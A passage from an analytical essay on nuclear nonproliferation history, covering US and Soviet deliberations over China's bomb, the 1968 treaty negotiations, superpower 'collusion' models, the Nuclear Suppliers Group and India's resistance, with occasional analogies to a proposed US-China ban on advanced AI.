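Kennedy's officials studied what the United States could do without Soviet cooperation, and the work continued under Lyndon Johnson after Kennedy's assassination in November 1963. Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, completed the most thorough assessment in April 1964. He concluded that an American air attack would take many sorties and that Taiwan's air force could not carry one out. He also found that the United States had no agents in China who could sabotage the facilities, and that a team of about 100 Taiwanese saboteurs could seriously damage a facility but not completely destroy it.

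Robert Johnson thought that even a successful attack would gain only four or five years, after which China would rebuild underground, and that China might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. He also doubted that the stakes justified the risk, because he expected that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power in Asia and that China would use it cautiously. Burr and Richelson consider that forecast far more accurate than Kennedy's fears. Supporters of an AI ban would reply that Johnson's reasoning does not apply to AI, because they do not think anyone could live safely with a rival's superintelligence.

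The planners also did not know what to hit. American analysts assumed that China would use plutonium, and they had mistaken a nuclear fuel plant at Baotou for a plutonium reactor. They thought the uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou was far from ready, but it produced its first weapons-grade uranium in January 1964, and a raid on Baotou alone would have left it running.

On 15 September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers decided that it was better to let China test a bomb than to attack unprovoked and alone, and Johnson approved. They still wanted to ask Moscow about a joint warning, or even joint preventive action. Ten days later Bundy raised the subject again with Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador. Dobrynin blamed Mao for the split between their countries, but he assumed that China would get the bomb and said it had no importance for either superpower. China tested its first device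 on 16 October, and the debris showed that it had used uranium.

Johnson had another reason to avoid a confrontation, since he was running as the peace candidate in a presidential election less than three weeks away. It is unclear how much this mattered, because he had been willing to approach Moscow during the campaign.

### Moscow asks the same question in 1969

Five years later, it was the Soviet Union that raised the idea of an attack with the United States. Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in March 1969, and over the following months the Soviet government hinted several times that it might strike China's nuclear facilities, according to the research organisation CNA. On 18 August Boris Davydov, an official at the Soviet embassy in Washington, asked a State Department specialist over lunch how the United States would react to such a strike.

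The Nixon administration did not encourage him. In early September a senior State Department official, Elliot Richardson, said publicly that the United States would be deeply concerned if the quarrel grew into a major breach of the peace. Nixon had begun to see China as a useful counterweight to Moscow. Burr and Richelson note one dissenting account, in which the journalist Patrick Tyler argues that Nixon seriously considered tacitly supporting a Soviet attack.

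Nobody has established whether Moscow meant to attack, but by sounding out foreign governments it persuaded the Chinese that the danger was real. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Sino Soviet Border Dispute Fact Sheet* (2023) says that China put its nuclear forces on full alert, for the only time in its history, and that its leaders had left Beijing by October. Border talks resumed that month. The threat may have led China to negotiate over territory, but China kept its nuclear weapons.

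In both years, the government that was asked had more to gain from China's goodwill than from destroying its bomb. Khrushchev still hoped to repair the communist alliance, and Nixon wanted an opening to Beijing. When a third power is strong enough to frighten two rivals, each of them would also like to have it on its side. India could put the United States and China in a similar position over AI.

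### How a treaty became possible

By the time of Davydov's lunch, the two governments had agreed on a treaty to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Several things had changed since 1963.

Moscow had less of an alliance with China left to protect. Hughes observed that during the public quarrel over the test ban, it argued openly against a Chinese bomb for the first time. It said it could not oppose nuclear weapons for West Germany while supplying them to China. This argument was a convenient excuse, but it also publicly committed the Soviet government to a position close to the American one.

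The German problem also became easier. Johnson stopped pushing the multilateral force at the end of 1964, and by late 1966 Washington had in effect abandoned shared ownership of nuclear weapons. The Soviets accepted that American warheads could stay in Western Europe under American control, and that NATO allies could discuss plans for using them. Rusk and Gromyko, now the Soviet foreign minister, worked out most of the wording in the autumn of 1966. West Germany's leaders disliked being the subject of this bargain, and in February 1967 Chancellor Kurt Georg Kiesinger complained of "atomic complicity" between the superpowers.

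Both governments had meanwhile learned from France and China how little control they had over an ally that wanted a bomb. Washington had failed to talk France out of building one, and Moscow had helped China and then lost it as an ally. After the Chinese test, American intelligence reported that leaders in India and Japan were considering weapons of their own. Johnson appointed a committee under Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy defence secretary, to recommend a policy. The committee considered attacking China's facilities and even blockading France's test sites in the Pacific, but in January 1965 it called for a treaty instead. Johnson did not act on the recommendation at once, and Rusk was so unconvinced that he encouraged studies of a "nuclear weapons bank" from which India could draw in a crisis.

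### The identical drafts of August 1967

On 24 August 1967 the American and Soviet delegates to the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee, a negotiating body in Geneva, submitted identical drafts of the Nonproliferation Treaty. Both drafts left the article on inspection blank because the two governments still disagreed about whether international inspectors or Western Europe's own nuclear agency, Euratom, should check countries such as West Germany. China had no seat on the committee, and France refused to take its seat.

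States without nuclear weapons had already set out their terms. In November 1965 the UN General Assembly had called for a treaty with an acceptable balance of obligations between nuclear and non-nuclear states. The 1967 drafts fell well short of that, and over the next few months Mexico, Sweden, India, Italy and others pressed for changes. They got a good number of them:

| Subject | Drafts of August 1967 | Treaty of July 1968 |
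|---|---|---|
| Disarmament | A statement of intent in the preamble | A binding duty to negotiate |
| Peaceful nuclear technology | A right to share in information | A right to share in equipment and materials too, with a duty on members to help |
| Duration | Unlimited | 25 years, after which members decide on an extension |
| Review | One conference, after five years | Further conferences every five years if a majority asks |

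The United States and Britain also offered to open their civilian nuclear plants to international inspectors, so that foreign companies could not complain that their American and British competitors escaped inspection. The Soviet Union made no such offer at the time.

The superpowers conceded less than other states wanted. Mexico wanted the disarmament article to name specific goals, including an end to weapons production and the elimination of stockpiles, but the superpowers kept it general and accepted no timetable. States that gave up the bomb also wanted protection from those that had it. In June 1968 the Security Council passed a resolution welcoming promises by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain to seek immediate Council action if anyone attacked or threatened such a state with nuclear weapons. Any of the three could still veto that action. India, which bordered nuclear-armed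 China, abstained.

The UN General Assembly endorsed the treaty in June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions, and 62 states signed it on 1 July, the day it opened for signature. France and China did not join until 1992.

Direct joint force against a major third power never went beyond an inquiry, while most of the world accepted a treaty that offered the excluded states some benefits. This comparison slightly overstates the treaty's success, because the treaty attempted an easier task. It left China with its bomb and recognised it as a nuclear-weapon state. In 1964, Robert Johnson thought the world might accept force against a country that openly flouted a general arms control agreement, but he expected China to have the bomb before anyone could negotiate such an agreement.

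## 1968–1991: how Washington and Moscow enforced the treaty together

The Nonproliferation Treaty came into force in March 1970 without several of the states closest to building a bomb, and it made no one responsible for stopping them. The United States and the Soviet Union largely took on that responsibility and kept it for the rest of the Cold War, while backing opposite sides in wars in Africa, Asia and the Middle East.

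The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman offer an explanation in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015). They use the word "collusion" because the two governments reached their understanding in private, sometimes disguised it, and cooperated at the expense of particular states.

### Why neither superpower would act alone

Their explanation rests on a game-theoretic model, in which each player chooses what serves it best given what it expects the others to do. The players are the two superpowers and all the states without nuclear weapons. According to *Article Review Forum 68*, a collection of scholars' reviews (Maddux and Macdonald, 2017), most non-nuclear states would rather go without the bomb than live in a world full of nuclear states, so they comply if they expect others to. A few want the bomb whatever the consequences.

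Each superpower lost something when another state got the bomb, but coercing that state also had drawbacks. Until well into the 1960s, though, each saw advantages in letting some of its own allies have nuclear weapons. Coe and Vaynman argue that the superpowers' trouble with France and China led both to see even a friendly state's bomb as a loss.

A superpower that acts alone bears the whole burden, and its rival may exploit the quarrel. If Washington cuts off aid to a government to make it give up a nuclear programme, Moscow can offer aid of its own and gain an ally. So the two need an understanding that neither will rescue a state the other is punishing. Coe and Vaynman find that the superpowers generally refused to help or reassure states that wanted the bomb.

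Before this model, scholars mostly described the treaty either as a grand bargain, in which states gave up the bomb in return for benefits, or as a cartel that the nuclear powers imposed. Coe and Vaynman think it had to be both. Most states had to comply willingly because there would otherwise be far too many to coerce. The nuclear powers still had to coerce the few determined states, which would otherwise arm and frighten their neighbours into doing the same.

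### An illustration with numbers

This example uses invented numbers and a simpler game than the one in the article. Suppose that each superpower loses 5 points whenever another state gets nuclear weapons, and that stopping that state takes 8 points. Neither superpower will act alone, because it would give up 8 points to avoid losing 5. If they split the burden, each gives up 4 points to avoid losing 5, so both are better off.

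They still have to trust each other. Suppose that half an effort achieves nothing, so a superpower that pays its 4 while the other pays nothing loses the money and gets a new nuclear state as well:

| | Moscow pays 4 | Moscow pays nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **Washington pays 4** | Each loses 4 | Washington loses 9, Moscow loses 5 |
| **Washington pays nothing** | Washington loses 5, Moscow loses 9 | Each loses 5 |

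If Washington is sure that Moscow will pay, it should pay too, since 4 is less than 5. If it expects Moscow to back out, it should keep its money. Joint enforcement and doing nothing are therefore both stable, as long as each side expects the other to do the same.

If the new nuclear state is a friend of Washington's, Washington might lose only 1 from its bomb, while Moscow loses 5. Washington won't give up 4 to help stop the bomb, and Moscow won give up 8 to stop it alone, so the state gets its bomb. Moscow could not solve this by compensating Washington for its help, because together they would give up 8 to avoid losing 6.

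Finally, suppose ten states want the bomb and each superpower is willing to spend 12 to stop them. That is enough for three joint actions, so the other seven states must comply willingly. If only six do, one state gets the bomb, and its neighbours may then decide they need bombs after all. The superpowers would then have more states to stop with the same budget.

### Which states joined cheaply, and which did not

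Verdier (2008), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, works out how the nuclear powers could have secured compliance most efficiently. He treats these powers as a single player, so he does not address whether rivals can cooperate, but he describes the other states in more detail.

He imagines pairs of neighbours in local arms races. If only one neighbour builds the bomb, it gains *z* minus *c* and the other loses *z*, where *z* measures how intense the rivalry is and *c* is the cost of building. If both build, each loses *c*, and if neither does, nothing changes. The nuclear powers offer a reward *a* to a state that gives up the bomb and threaten a penalty *d* against one that refuses to join the treaty.

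If the neighbour stays unarmed, a state gets *a* by joining and complying, and *z − c − d* by refusing and building, so it joins when *a + d* is at least *z − c*. The condition is the same if the neighbour arms. Suppose again, with invented numbers, that a bomb costs 4. A state in a rivalry worth 5 will join if the reward and penalty add up to at least 1, while a state in a rivalry worth 10 needs them to add up to at least 6. Because inspectors will not catch every cheat, the nuclear powers also need a separate penalty for states that join and then build a bomb in secret.

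Offering every country what the most reluctant one demands would be wasteful. Individual deals avoid this, but each one takes work to negotiate. Verdier concludes that the most efficient policy is to offer everyone the same modest treaty, add private deals for states that need more, and exclude and punish states that would demand too much to join.

In his account, the treaty alone was enough for countries such as Mexico, Peru and Senegal, which had no disputes in which a bomb would help. It was also enough for Sweden, which could have built one. Prime Minister Tage Erlander told the Americans in 1963 that Sweden did not want to, but that its decision would depend on whether West Germany got nuclear weapons. Most NATO members, the Soviet Union's European allies, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan also had a superpower's protection, and some received threats as well. Israel, India and Pakistan did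 not join the treaty.

The rewards in the treaty may have mattered less than this suggests. Vaynman's review in *Forum on "The Origins of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime"* (Gavin, Gheorghe and colleagues, 2015) cites research by Dane Swango on the promise of help with civilian nuclear power. The United States was already giving such help, and the treaty did not stop it from helping non-members. The promise also appealed mainly to countries with little nuclear technology, which worried Washington least. If Swango is right, many countries joined because they had little use for a bomb, and the superpowers got their compliance with little effort. That would still have left the superpowers more resources for the difficult cases.

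### The Kalahari test site

In the summer of 1977 a Soviet satellite photographed what looked like preparations for a nuclear test in South Africa's part of the Kalahari Desert. On 6 August a Soviet diplomat in Washington delivered a message from Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, asking President Carter to help prevent the test. Moscow sent similar appeals to Britain, France and West Germany. American intelligence examined the site and also concluded that it was probably for nuclear tests.

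Western governments then put pressure on South Africa. France, whose companies were building South Africa's first nuclear power station, warned of serious consequences. On 23 August Carter announced that South Africa had promised not to test a nuclear explosive, then or in the future.

Moscow had the photographs but no diplomatic relations with South Africa and no influence there. Western governments could put pressure on Pretoria, but they might not have looked at the desert in time on their own. Neither side tried to gain an advantage by protecting South Africa, whose system of racial rule made it an embarrassing ally. The model predicts this behavior when another state's bomb would hurt both superpowers.

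But the Soviet Union had another motive. By making the accusation public within days, it embarrassed the West in front of African governments. It also gave up very little, because Western countries did nearly all the coercing. The case shows that Washington and Moscow could share information and press for the same result, but it is weak evidence that either would make a large sacrifice for the other's benefit.

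Washington and Moscow stopped only the test South Africa had planned for 1977, a rehearsal without the uranium core because the country had not yet enriched enough uranium for a weapon. The weapons programme continued in secret, and by 1989 South Africa had built six bombs. President F. W. de Klerk then had them dismantled, and the country joined the treaty in 1991.

### The Nuclear Suppliers Group

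India's 1974 nuclear test used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Afterwards, the superpowers tried to tighten control over nuclear exports. In 1975 officials from the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan began meeting in London. Their meetings developed into the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

The main worry was equipment for enriching uranium or for separating plutonium from used reactor fuel (reprocessing), since either process can produce the material for a bomb. French and West German companies had been offering this equipment to help win reactor orders. The group's members agreed to hold back from selling it and to attach stricter inspection terms to reactor sales.

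The Soviet Union supported the group early on. US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger complained that the Western European allies had been the "most troublesome", according to William Burr's research, which Gavin and colleagues discuss. France, still outside the treaty, held out longest and probably joined to avoid being isolated. Britain and Canada wanted tighter rules than the United States did.

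In 1975 West Germany agreed to sell Brazil reactors, an enrichment plant and a reprocessing plant. Brazil had not signed the treaty, but West Germany argued that the treaty allowed the sale. The United States pressed both countries for years. West Germany never formally cancelled the deal, but it delayed the work and delivered much less than it had promised. A US–Chinese ban on AI projects could run into similar trouble with the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which all supply chips or the machines that make them.

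*Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (Gheorghe 2019) argues that competition between suppliers largely determined how far nuclear weapons spread. A buyer with many possible suppliers can make them bid against each other. They compete on price and quality, but also by asking fewer questions about what the buyer will do with the equipment. Sanctions and even air strikes then achieve less, because the buyer can replace what it loses.

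To test this, Gheorghe traced the suppliers of 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors and 254 enrichment and reprocessing plants. Seven states acquired nuclear weapons between 1945 and 1974, when the superpowers hardly regulated the nuclear market, and two did between 1975 and 1990, when they regulated it. North Korea acquired weapons after 1991, but South Africa gave up its own, so the total was still nine in 2014. Sales of enrichment and reprocessing equipment fell steeply after 1975.

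The drop from seven new nuclear states to two is weaker evidence of the suppliers' group's effect than it looks, because the seven include the United States and the Soviet Union, which no such group could have stopped. Without them, a new nuclear state appeared about every six years before 1975 and about every eight years from then until 1990. But many more countries had reactors and trained engineers by the later period, so one might have expected the pace to increase. The fall in equipment sales is stronger evidence that the group made a difference.

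Gheorghe also argues that great powers regulate the market best when there is only one, and worst when several compete fiercely. Two fiercely competing powers would manage only weak regulation, a discouraging prediction for Washington and Beijing. But US–Soviet cooperation on nuclear exports was fairly durable. It survived the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, and American and Soviet officials still held regular talks on nonproliferation in the mid-1980s.

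### How the United States restrained its allies

In the mid-1970s, South Korea planned to buy a reprocessing plant from France. The United States threatened to stop supplying fuel and equipment for a reactor under construction there, and promised to keep its troops in the country. Verdier credits these measures with blocking the sale. The promise looked less reliable after Carter took office in 1977 intending to withdraw American ground troops, a plan he later suspended.

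The United States put similar pressure on Taiwan in 1975 and 1976, but Taiwan's weapons research continued. In 1988 a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist who had been a CIA informant left for the United States. Washington then made Taiwan shut down the research reactor that could have provided plutonium for a weapon.

Protection alone does not seem to have been enough to restrain West Germany either. In *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, Gerzhoy studies the country's nuclear ambitions between 1954 and 1969 and finds that the United States may also have had to threaten to withdraw that protection. An ally that depends on a superpower for its defence has good reason to take such a threat seriously.

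In these three cases the United States did most of the enforcement itself, which one would not expect from the first version of the numerical example. But a government can stop a state much more easily if it supplies that state's fuel and defends its borders. Suppose that each superpower has one ally that wants the bomb, and that a superpower loses 3 by restraining its own ally. If the ally gets the bomb, its patron loses 1 and the other superpower loses 5. Neither patron would restrain its ally just to avoid its own loss of 1. If each agrees to restrain its ally on condition that the other does so too, each loses 3 instead of 6.

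In much of the joint enforcement, each superpower probably policed its own side. The Soviet Union kept its European allies from building nuclear weapons, and in 1985 it persuaded North Korea to join the treaty by promising it nuclear power stations. This approach is easier for rivals than joint operations, because neither has to let the other coerce its allies. It would be of little use against a state that depends on neither.

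Bell (2023) attributes the success of American nonproliferation policy partly to American military, economic and nuclear-industrial power, and partly to domestic agreement on the policy. These advantages would have helped the United States restrain South Korea and Taiwan even without Soviet help. But it needed Moscow to restrain its own allies in the same way, since denying South Korea a bomb would have been much harder if North Korea had been getting one.

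### Israel and Pakistan

The United States tried to stop Israel from building nuclear weapons in the 1960s and failed. In 1968 the Johnson administration agreed to sell Israel F-4 Phantom fighters without requiring it to sign the Nonproliferation Treaty. The following year President Nixon reached a private understanding with the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir. Israel would not test a weapon or announce that it had one, and Washington would stop pressing it to join the treaty.

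Pakistan got harsher treatment at first. The United States cut off most aid in April 1979 because Pakistan was secretly building an enrichment plant. That December, Soviet troops invaded neighbouring Afghanistan, and Washington needed Pakistan's help to supply the Afghan resistance. Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, said the Americans still objected to the nuclear programme but "we will now set that aside for the time being." The Reagan administration gave Pakistan billions of dollars in aid, and Pakistan refrained from testing a bomb. The United States cut off aid again in 1990, after the Soviet army had left Afghanistan, but by then Pakistan could build nuclear weapons.

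The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan gave Washington much more to lose from a confrontation with Pakistan. Moscow could hardly ask Washington to join in pressuring a country that was helping to fight the Soviet army. According to the historian Balazs Szalontai, Moscow was instead willing to tolerate an Indian attack on Pakistan's nuclear sites.

Scholars disagree about whether Washington gave up on nonproliferation in these cases. Maddux and Macdonald discuss the work of Or Rabinowitz and Nicholas Miller, who think that getting Israel, Pakistan and South Africa to keep their weapons untested and unannounced was a second-best form of nonproliferation, because an open test might have pushed neighbours into building bombs too. That may well be true of Israel, whose rivals had strong reasons to respond to a public test. But Macdonald suspects that the United States would have gone further against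 all three if they had been less useful to it, and Brown's remark supports her.

The Soviet Union treated India in much the same way. Szalontai found that Indian criticism of the Nonproliferation Treaty in 1967 and 1968 annoyed Moscow, which feared it would encourage West Germany to stay out. A Soviet diplomat said privately that the treaty was aimed at West Germany, and that an Indian or Pakistani bomb would not cause serious international tension. Moscow did not criticise India when it tested a device. By then, West Germany had signed the treaty, and a nuclear India looked useful against China.

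The nuclear order survived even though the Cold War superpowers tolerated nuclear weapons in a few friendly states. By its supporters' reasoning, a ban on superintelligence could not allow any exceptions, so Washington and Beijing would have to act against friendly states too.

### What historians doubt about the model

The historian Leopoldo Nuti, in Maddux and Macdonald's collection, accepts that the superpowers colluded but doubts that trouble with France and China was the decisive reason. By the 1960s the Soviet Union could strike American territory, and both governments wanted to reduce the risk of war in Europe. Keeping the bomb from West Germany was essential to that. For Nuti, nonproliferation was partly a by-product of this wider settlement, and both superpowers set it aside when something more urgent came up.

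The Soviet diplomat's remark fits Nuti's account better than Coe and Vaynman's. Which account is right affects how far the model applies elsewhere. If unruly allies led Washington and Moscow to cooperate, the United States and China might start to cooperate once AI made their own partners harder to control. If cooperation required a direct threat to both homelands and a dispute as dangerous as the one over Germany, the United States and China would need a comparable fear of each other.

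Nuti also objects that the model divides the world into nuclear and non-nuclear states, although many governments stopped somewhere in between, and that it takes too little account of changing circumstances. Adjusting the model's numbers afterwards can explain the treatment of Pakistan in 1979 and 1981, but it can also explain almost anything else. A fair test would estimate how much a patron valued its friend before looking at what the patron did. Coe and Vaynman did compare the model's predictions with data on how the superpowers reacted when states refused to join the treaty or broke it, and found support for the predictions.

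Others question how much the superpowers coerced anyone. Roland Popp, one of the historians whom Gavin and colleagues review, writes that coercion was not the superpowers' preferred option during the Cold War. Miller adds that they seldom planned ahead. They spread nuclear technology in the 1950s, when their lead was greatest, and mostly tightened the rules after a shock such as the Chinese or Indian nuclear test. Washington acted on the trade in centrifuge technology only after the exposure of A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani engineer who sold it abroad.

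Most of the evidence comes from American and Western European archives. Vaynman notes that the new histories reveal little about Soviet decisions, including whether Moscow pressed France or West Germany over the suppliers' group. Historians can show that the American and Soviet governments often wanted the same thing and avoided undercutting each other, but they know much less about what the Soviet Union gave up to make that possible.

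## 1960–2008: how states shut out of strategic technologies responded

The foreign minister also needs to guess what other excluded governments would do. American officials made the same guess about the bomb in 1963 and were too pessimistic. President Kennedy warned that as many as 25 new states might acquire nuclear weapons within a decade, while his Defense Department predicted eight (Knox and Squassoni, 2021), but only nine countries have them today.

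Most governments went without nuclear weapons. Those that could have built them, or wanted to, responded to pressure in very different ways, and several changed course.

### Accepting the rules for a price

West Germany and Japan signed the Nonproliferation Treaty within two years of its opening but put off ratifying it, West Germany until 1975 and Japan until 1976. Both had American protection and bought American reactor fuel, so refusing outright could have done them serious harm. They used the delay to bargain, because they worried that international inspectors would learn trade secrets and that the rules would shut them out of profitable parts of the nuclear industry. West Germany got an arrangement under which Euratom's inspectors did much of the work and the IAEA checked their findings. Japan held out until it got terms as good as Euratom's.

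Neither country gave up the right to enrich uranium or reprocess used fuel. In 1977 the Carter administration tried to keep Japan from starting a new reprocessing plant at Tokai, but Japan insisted, and the United States let the plant run within limits. Japan has since accumulated tonnes of separated plutonium. It has followed nonproliferation rules for half a century, but it has most of what it would need to build a bomb and could probably do so fairly quickly.

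### Building alone

France built its bomb partly because it doubted that the United States would risk its own cities to defend Paris. American law had barred the sharing of weapons secrets since 1946, and in 1958 the United States relaxed the rule for Britain but not for France. The French built their own enrichment plant. In the mid-1960s the United States refused to let French weapons laboratories buy its most powerful computers, made by Control Data. France still tested a hydrogen bomb in 1968.

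The computer embargo helped persuade the French government to launch the Plan Calcul in 1966, a subsidised effort to create a national computer industry. The company set up under the plan first sold an American-designed machine, always depended on state support, and merged in 1976 with a firm controlled by the American company Honeywell.

The United States never pressed France very hard to give up nuclear weapons. In *Stopping the Bomb*, which Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019) discuss, the political scientist Nicholas Miller found that the United States rarely threatened sanctions over nuclear weapons before 1964. Kennedy offered France missiles if it joined the multilateral force. Coe thinks such offers failed because France expected to get the benefits whether or not it gave up the bomb.

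The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognised France as a nuclear-weapon state, but President de Gaulle's government still refused to sign. The French embassy in Washington complained in a note that the draft "sanctions the supremacy of some countries over the rest" (quoted in Dombey, *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*).

In June 1959, the Soviet Union cut off its help and told China it would not supply a promised sample weapon. China named its bomb project 596 after that date and continued the work through a famine that killed tens of millions of people. It tested a hydrogen bomb less than three years after its first fission device. The cut-off probably delayed China somewhat, but by then the Soviets had helped it train its engineers and start its main plants.

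### Building in secret, or stopping short

Pakistan's leader, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, decided in January 1972 to seek a nuclear bomb, weeks after India defeated his country in a war and helped Bangladesh break away. Pakistan arranged to buy a reprocessing plant from France, which backed out in 1978 under American pressure. By then A. Q. Khan had brought home centrifuge designs from the Netherlands, where he had worked for a contractor to a European enrichment company, and Pakistan was buying the parts through front companies. Losing the French plant delayed Pakistan's work on plutonium, so it relied mainly on enriched uranium for its first weapons.

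American sanctions in 1977 and 1978 did not persuade Pakistan to give up its nuclear weapons program. Miller suggests that something more valuable, such as a stronger formal alliance, might have done so. Coe sees the same problem as with France, since Pakistan expected American aid in any case and received it in the 1980s.

Iraq joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, admitted inspectors to its declared sites and later built a weapons programme elsewhere. Its membership helped reassure other governments, which had little idea how much Iraq was hiding until it lost the Gulf War in 1991.

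A state can also trade an unfinished programme for concessions. Libya gave up its centrifuges, most of which it had bought from Khan's network, in 2003 in return for an end to its isolation. North Korea froze its plutonium production in 1994 in exchange for fuel oil and a promise of reactors, though that bargain collapsed in 2002. The more a state has built, the harder it is for others to believe that it will stop. The governments offering concessions must be credible too. Miller (2019) recommends that governments make sanctions relief prompt and meaningful, and that they sometimes settle the nuclear question without waiting for the other state to improve its behaviour in other areas.

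### India's long refusal

India tried most of these responses. China defeated it in a border war in 1962 and tested a nuclear bomb in 1964. Prime Minister Lal Bahadur Shastri began to look into an underground nuclear explosion. India also asked the nuclear powers for protection, an effort that Singh (1998) calls fruitless in *Against Nuclear Apartheid*. India proposed a nondiscriminatory nonproliferation treaty in 1965, and in 1968 it decided not to sign the one the superpowers had drafted.

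In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device in the Rajasthan desert and described the test as peaceful. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, leaving a power reactor half-built. India finished the reactor itself and brought it into commercial operation in 1981. Other foreign suppliers gradually stopped nuclear sales to India, although President Carter waived a 1978 American law so that India could still get fuel.

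India did not test again for 24 years. Foreign pressure played some part in this, though Singh presents it as unique restraint. In late 1995 American satellites spotted preparations for a test, and Prime Minister Narasimha Rao called it off after the Clinton administration protested. Before the 1998 tests, Indian engineers did much of their work at night and put the equipment back before the satellites passed over, and American intelligence missed the preparations. India carried out three tests on 11 May and two more on 13 May. Pakistan tested its own weapons two weeks later.

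Singh, then an adviser to Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee and soon afterwards foreign minister, wrote that India had tested for security reasons, not domestic political ones. Vajpayee's Hindu nationalist party had taken office only two months before the tests, so this denial deserves some scepticism. The Arms Control Association's *Indian Ambitions and the Limits of American Influence* describes a wider consensus that nuclear weapons were essential to security and a strong public desire for international recognition, and suggests that another government might well have tested eventually. A critic in the South Asian magazine Himal argued that India was safer by 1998 than it had been ten years before, because its relations with China and other neighbours had improved.

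### Substitutes for computers and rocket engines

Other governments also restricted exports to India of goods that had civilian uses. In the 1980s India wanted to buy a Cray supercomputer, but the United States worried that Indian scientists would use it to design weapons. After long negotiations, the United States approved a less powerful model for weather forecasting and restricted who could use it.

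In 1988 the Indian government set up a research centre, C-DAC, to build its own supercomputer, and three years later the centre unveiled PARAM 8000. The machine linked dozens of cheap British chips, called transputers, and divided each calculation among them, rather than relying on fast, specialised processors like Cray's. This worked well enough on suitable problems, but programmers had to rewrite software for it, and the machine usually ran far below its theoretical speed. India got around a ban on finished supercomputers because it could still buy the parts.

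India's cryogenic rocket engine took much longer. Such engines burn liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen, which give more push for their weight than other fuels, and India wanted one to lift heavy communications satellites into high orbits. In 1991 it agreed to buy engines and the technology to make them from the Soviet space agency Glavkosmos. The United States said the deal violated international guidelines on missile exports and in 1992 imposed sanctions on both sides. In 1993 Russia agreed to supply engines without the technology.

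The argument that the engine could be used in missiles was fairly weak. Cryogenic fuels boil away, so a missile that uses them cannot stay fuelled and ready for launch, and India had flown its Agni ballistic missile in 1989 without such an engine. The refusal to share the technology mainly affected India's civilian space programme. India first flew its new rocket in 2001 with a Russian engine. India's own engine failed on its first flight, in April 2010, and succeeded in January 2014, some twenty years after Russia withheld the technology. Meanwhile, India paid Europe's Arianespace to launch many of its larger satellites.

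Some of that delay had domestic causes. In 1994 Indian police arrested S. Nambi Narayanan, the head of the cryogenic project, on spying charges that later proved false. Nuclear power also fell behind, partly for domestic reasons. In the 1980s India's planners expected 10,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000, but got less than 3,000. Tight budgets and poor management contributed, along with shortages of foreign equipment and uranium. Supporters of technology controls tend to attribute every delay to the controls, and the excluded government also has reasons to blame them.

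### "Nuclear apartheid"

Besides the export bans, Singh objected to the different standards of security applied to different countries, which he called "a sort of international nuclear apartheid." He asked why nuclear deterrence would not work in India if it protected the West. American allies had a nuclear umbrella and China had its own bomb. In his account, only Africa and southern Asia had neither.

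Singh was especially angry about the 1990s. While the Non-Proliferation Treaty had an expiry date, India could hope that the division between nuclear and non-nuclear states was temporary, but the treaty's indefinite extension in 1995 seemed to make it permanent. The following year negotiators completed a treaty to ban all nuclear tests, which would take effect only after 44 named countries, including India, had joined. Singh said this clause coerced India in breach of treaty law. That seems an exaggeration, since India remained free to stay out and has done so, but the clause did expose India to blame for blocking a popular agreement. He also accused China of helping Pakistan build its bomb, and the United States of being unwilling or unable to stop it.

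Joseph Nye, a Harvard political scientist who had worked on nonproliferation policy in the Carter administration, had answered the general complaint in 1985. He admitted that the treaty was unequal, but thought most countries were still safer under it than they would be if every state claimed an equal right to the bomb. He believed the inequality could be justified if the nuclear states met obligations in return. In an earlier article, *Maintaining a Nonproliferation Regime*, he had warned readers that he was responsible for much of the policy he was discussing. Ukraine later gave up the Soviet warheads on its soil in exchange for assurances about its borders. After Russia invaded Ukraine, Nye (2022) still maintained that all countries would gain more in the long run from a strong nonproliferation system than from arsenals of their own.

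Nye's argument works well for a country such as Sweden, whose neighbours would also stay unarmed. It works much less well for India. China already had the bomb when the treaty opened for signature and was free to keep it, so joining would have bound India but not its most powerful rival. Pakistan stayed unarmed for some years after that, but it also refused to sign.

Singh's demand for either universal disarmament or equal security for all also has a weakness, because equal security would give every threatened country a case for the bomb. Yet in his essay he presents India as a responsible new nuclear power and asks the world to accept it as one. In *Engaging India*, Strobe Talbott, the American diplomat who negotiated with Singh after the tests, traces them to long-standing differences over the rules. India disliked the rules, but it also wanted to be one of the countries that benefited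 from them.

### The exemption of 2008

India got much of what it wanted from the United States. In July 2005 President George W. Bush and India's prime minister, Manmohan Singh, announced that their countries would resume civilian nuclear trade. India agreed to open 14 of its 22 reactors to permanent inspection and to continue its voluntary moratorium on testing. In September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from the rule that buyers must accept inspection of all their nuclear sites. The group decides by consensus, and Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were among the last members to give way to American lobbying.

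The exemption let India import uranium without joining the treaty or giving up any weapons. India badly needed the uranium because fuel shortages were holding back its reactors. The suppliers had organised in response to India's 1974 test, and they exempted India 34 years later because Washington wanted a strong partner in Asia, partly to balance China.

Pakistan asked for a similar deal, and the United States refused. Pakistan's supporters could make the same complaint India had made. A few months before the 1998 tests, The Christian Science Monitor's *Dispel South Asia's Nuclear Cloud* had already described American sanctions on Pakistan as a form of "nuclear apartheid". If the United States and China imposed an AI ban, each might be tempted to win India's support by offering it an exception.

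### Whether sanctions stop nuclear programmes

Once a state has started a weapons programme, sanctions usually fail to stop it. *Stopping the Bomb* counts 22 attempts to use sanctions this way, of which three succeeded, according to Matthew Fuhrmann's review. But the count excludes any government that never started a programme because it expected sanctions to hurt.

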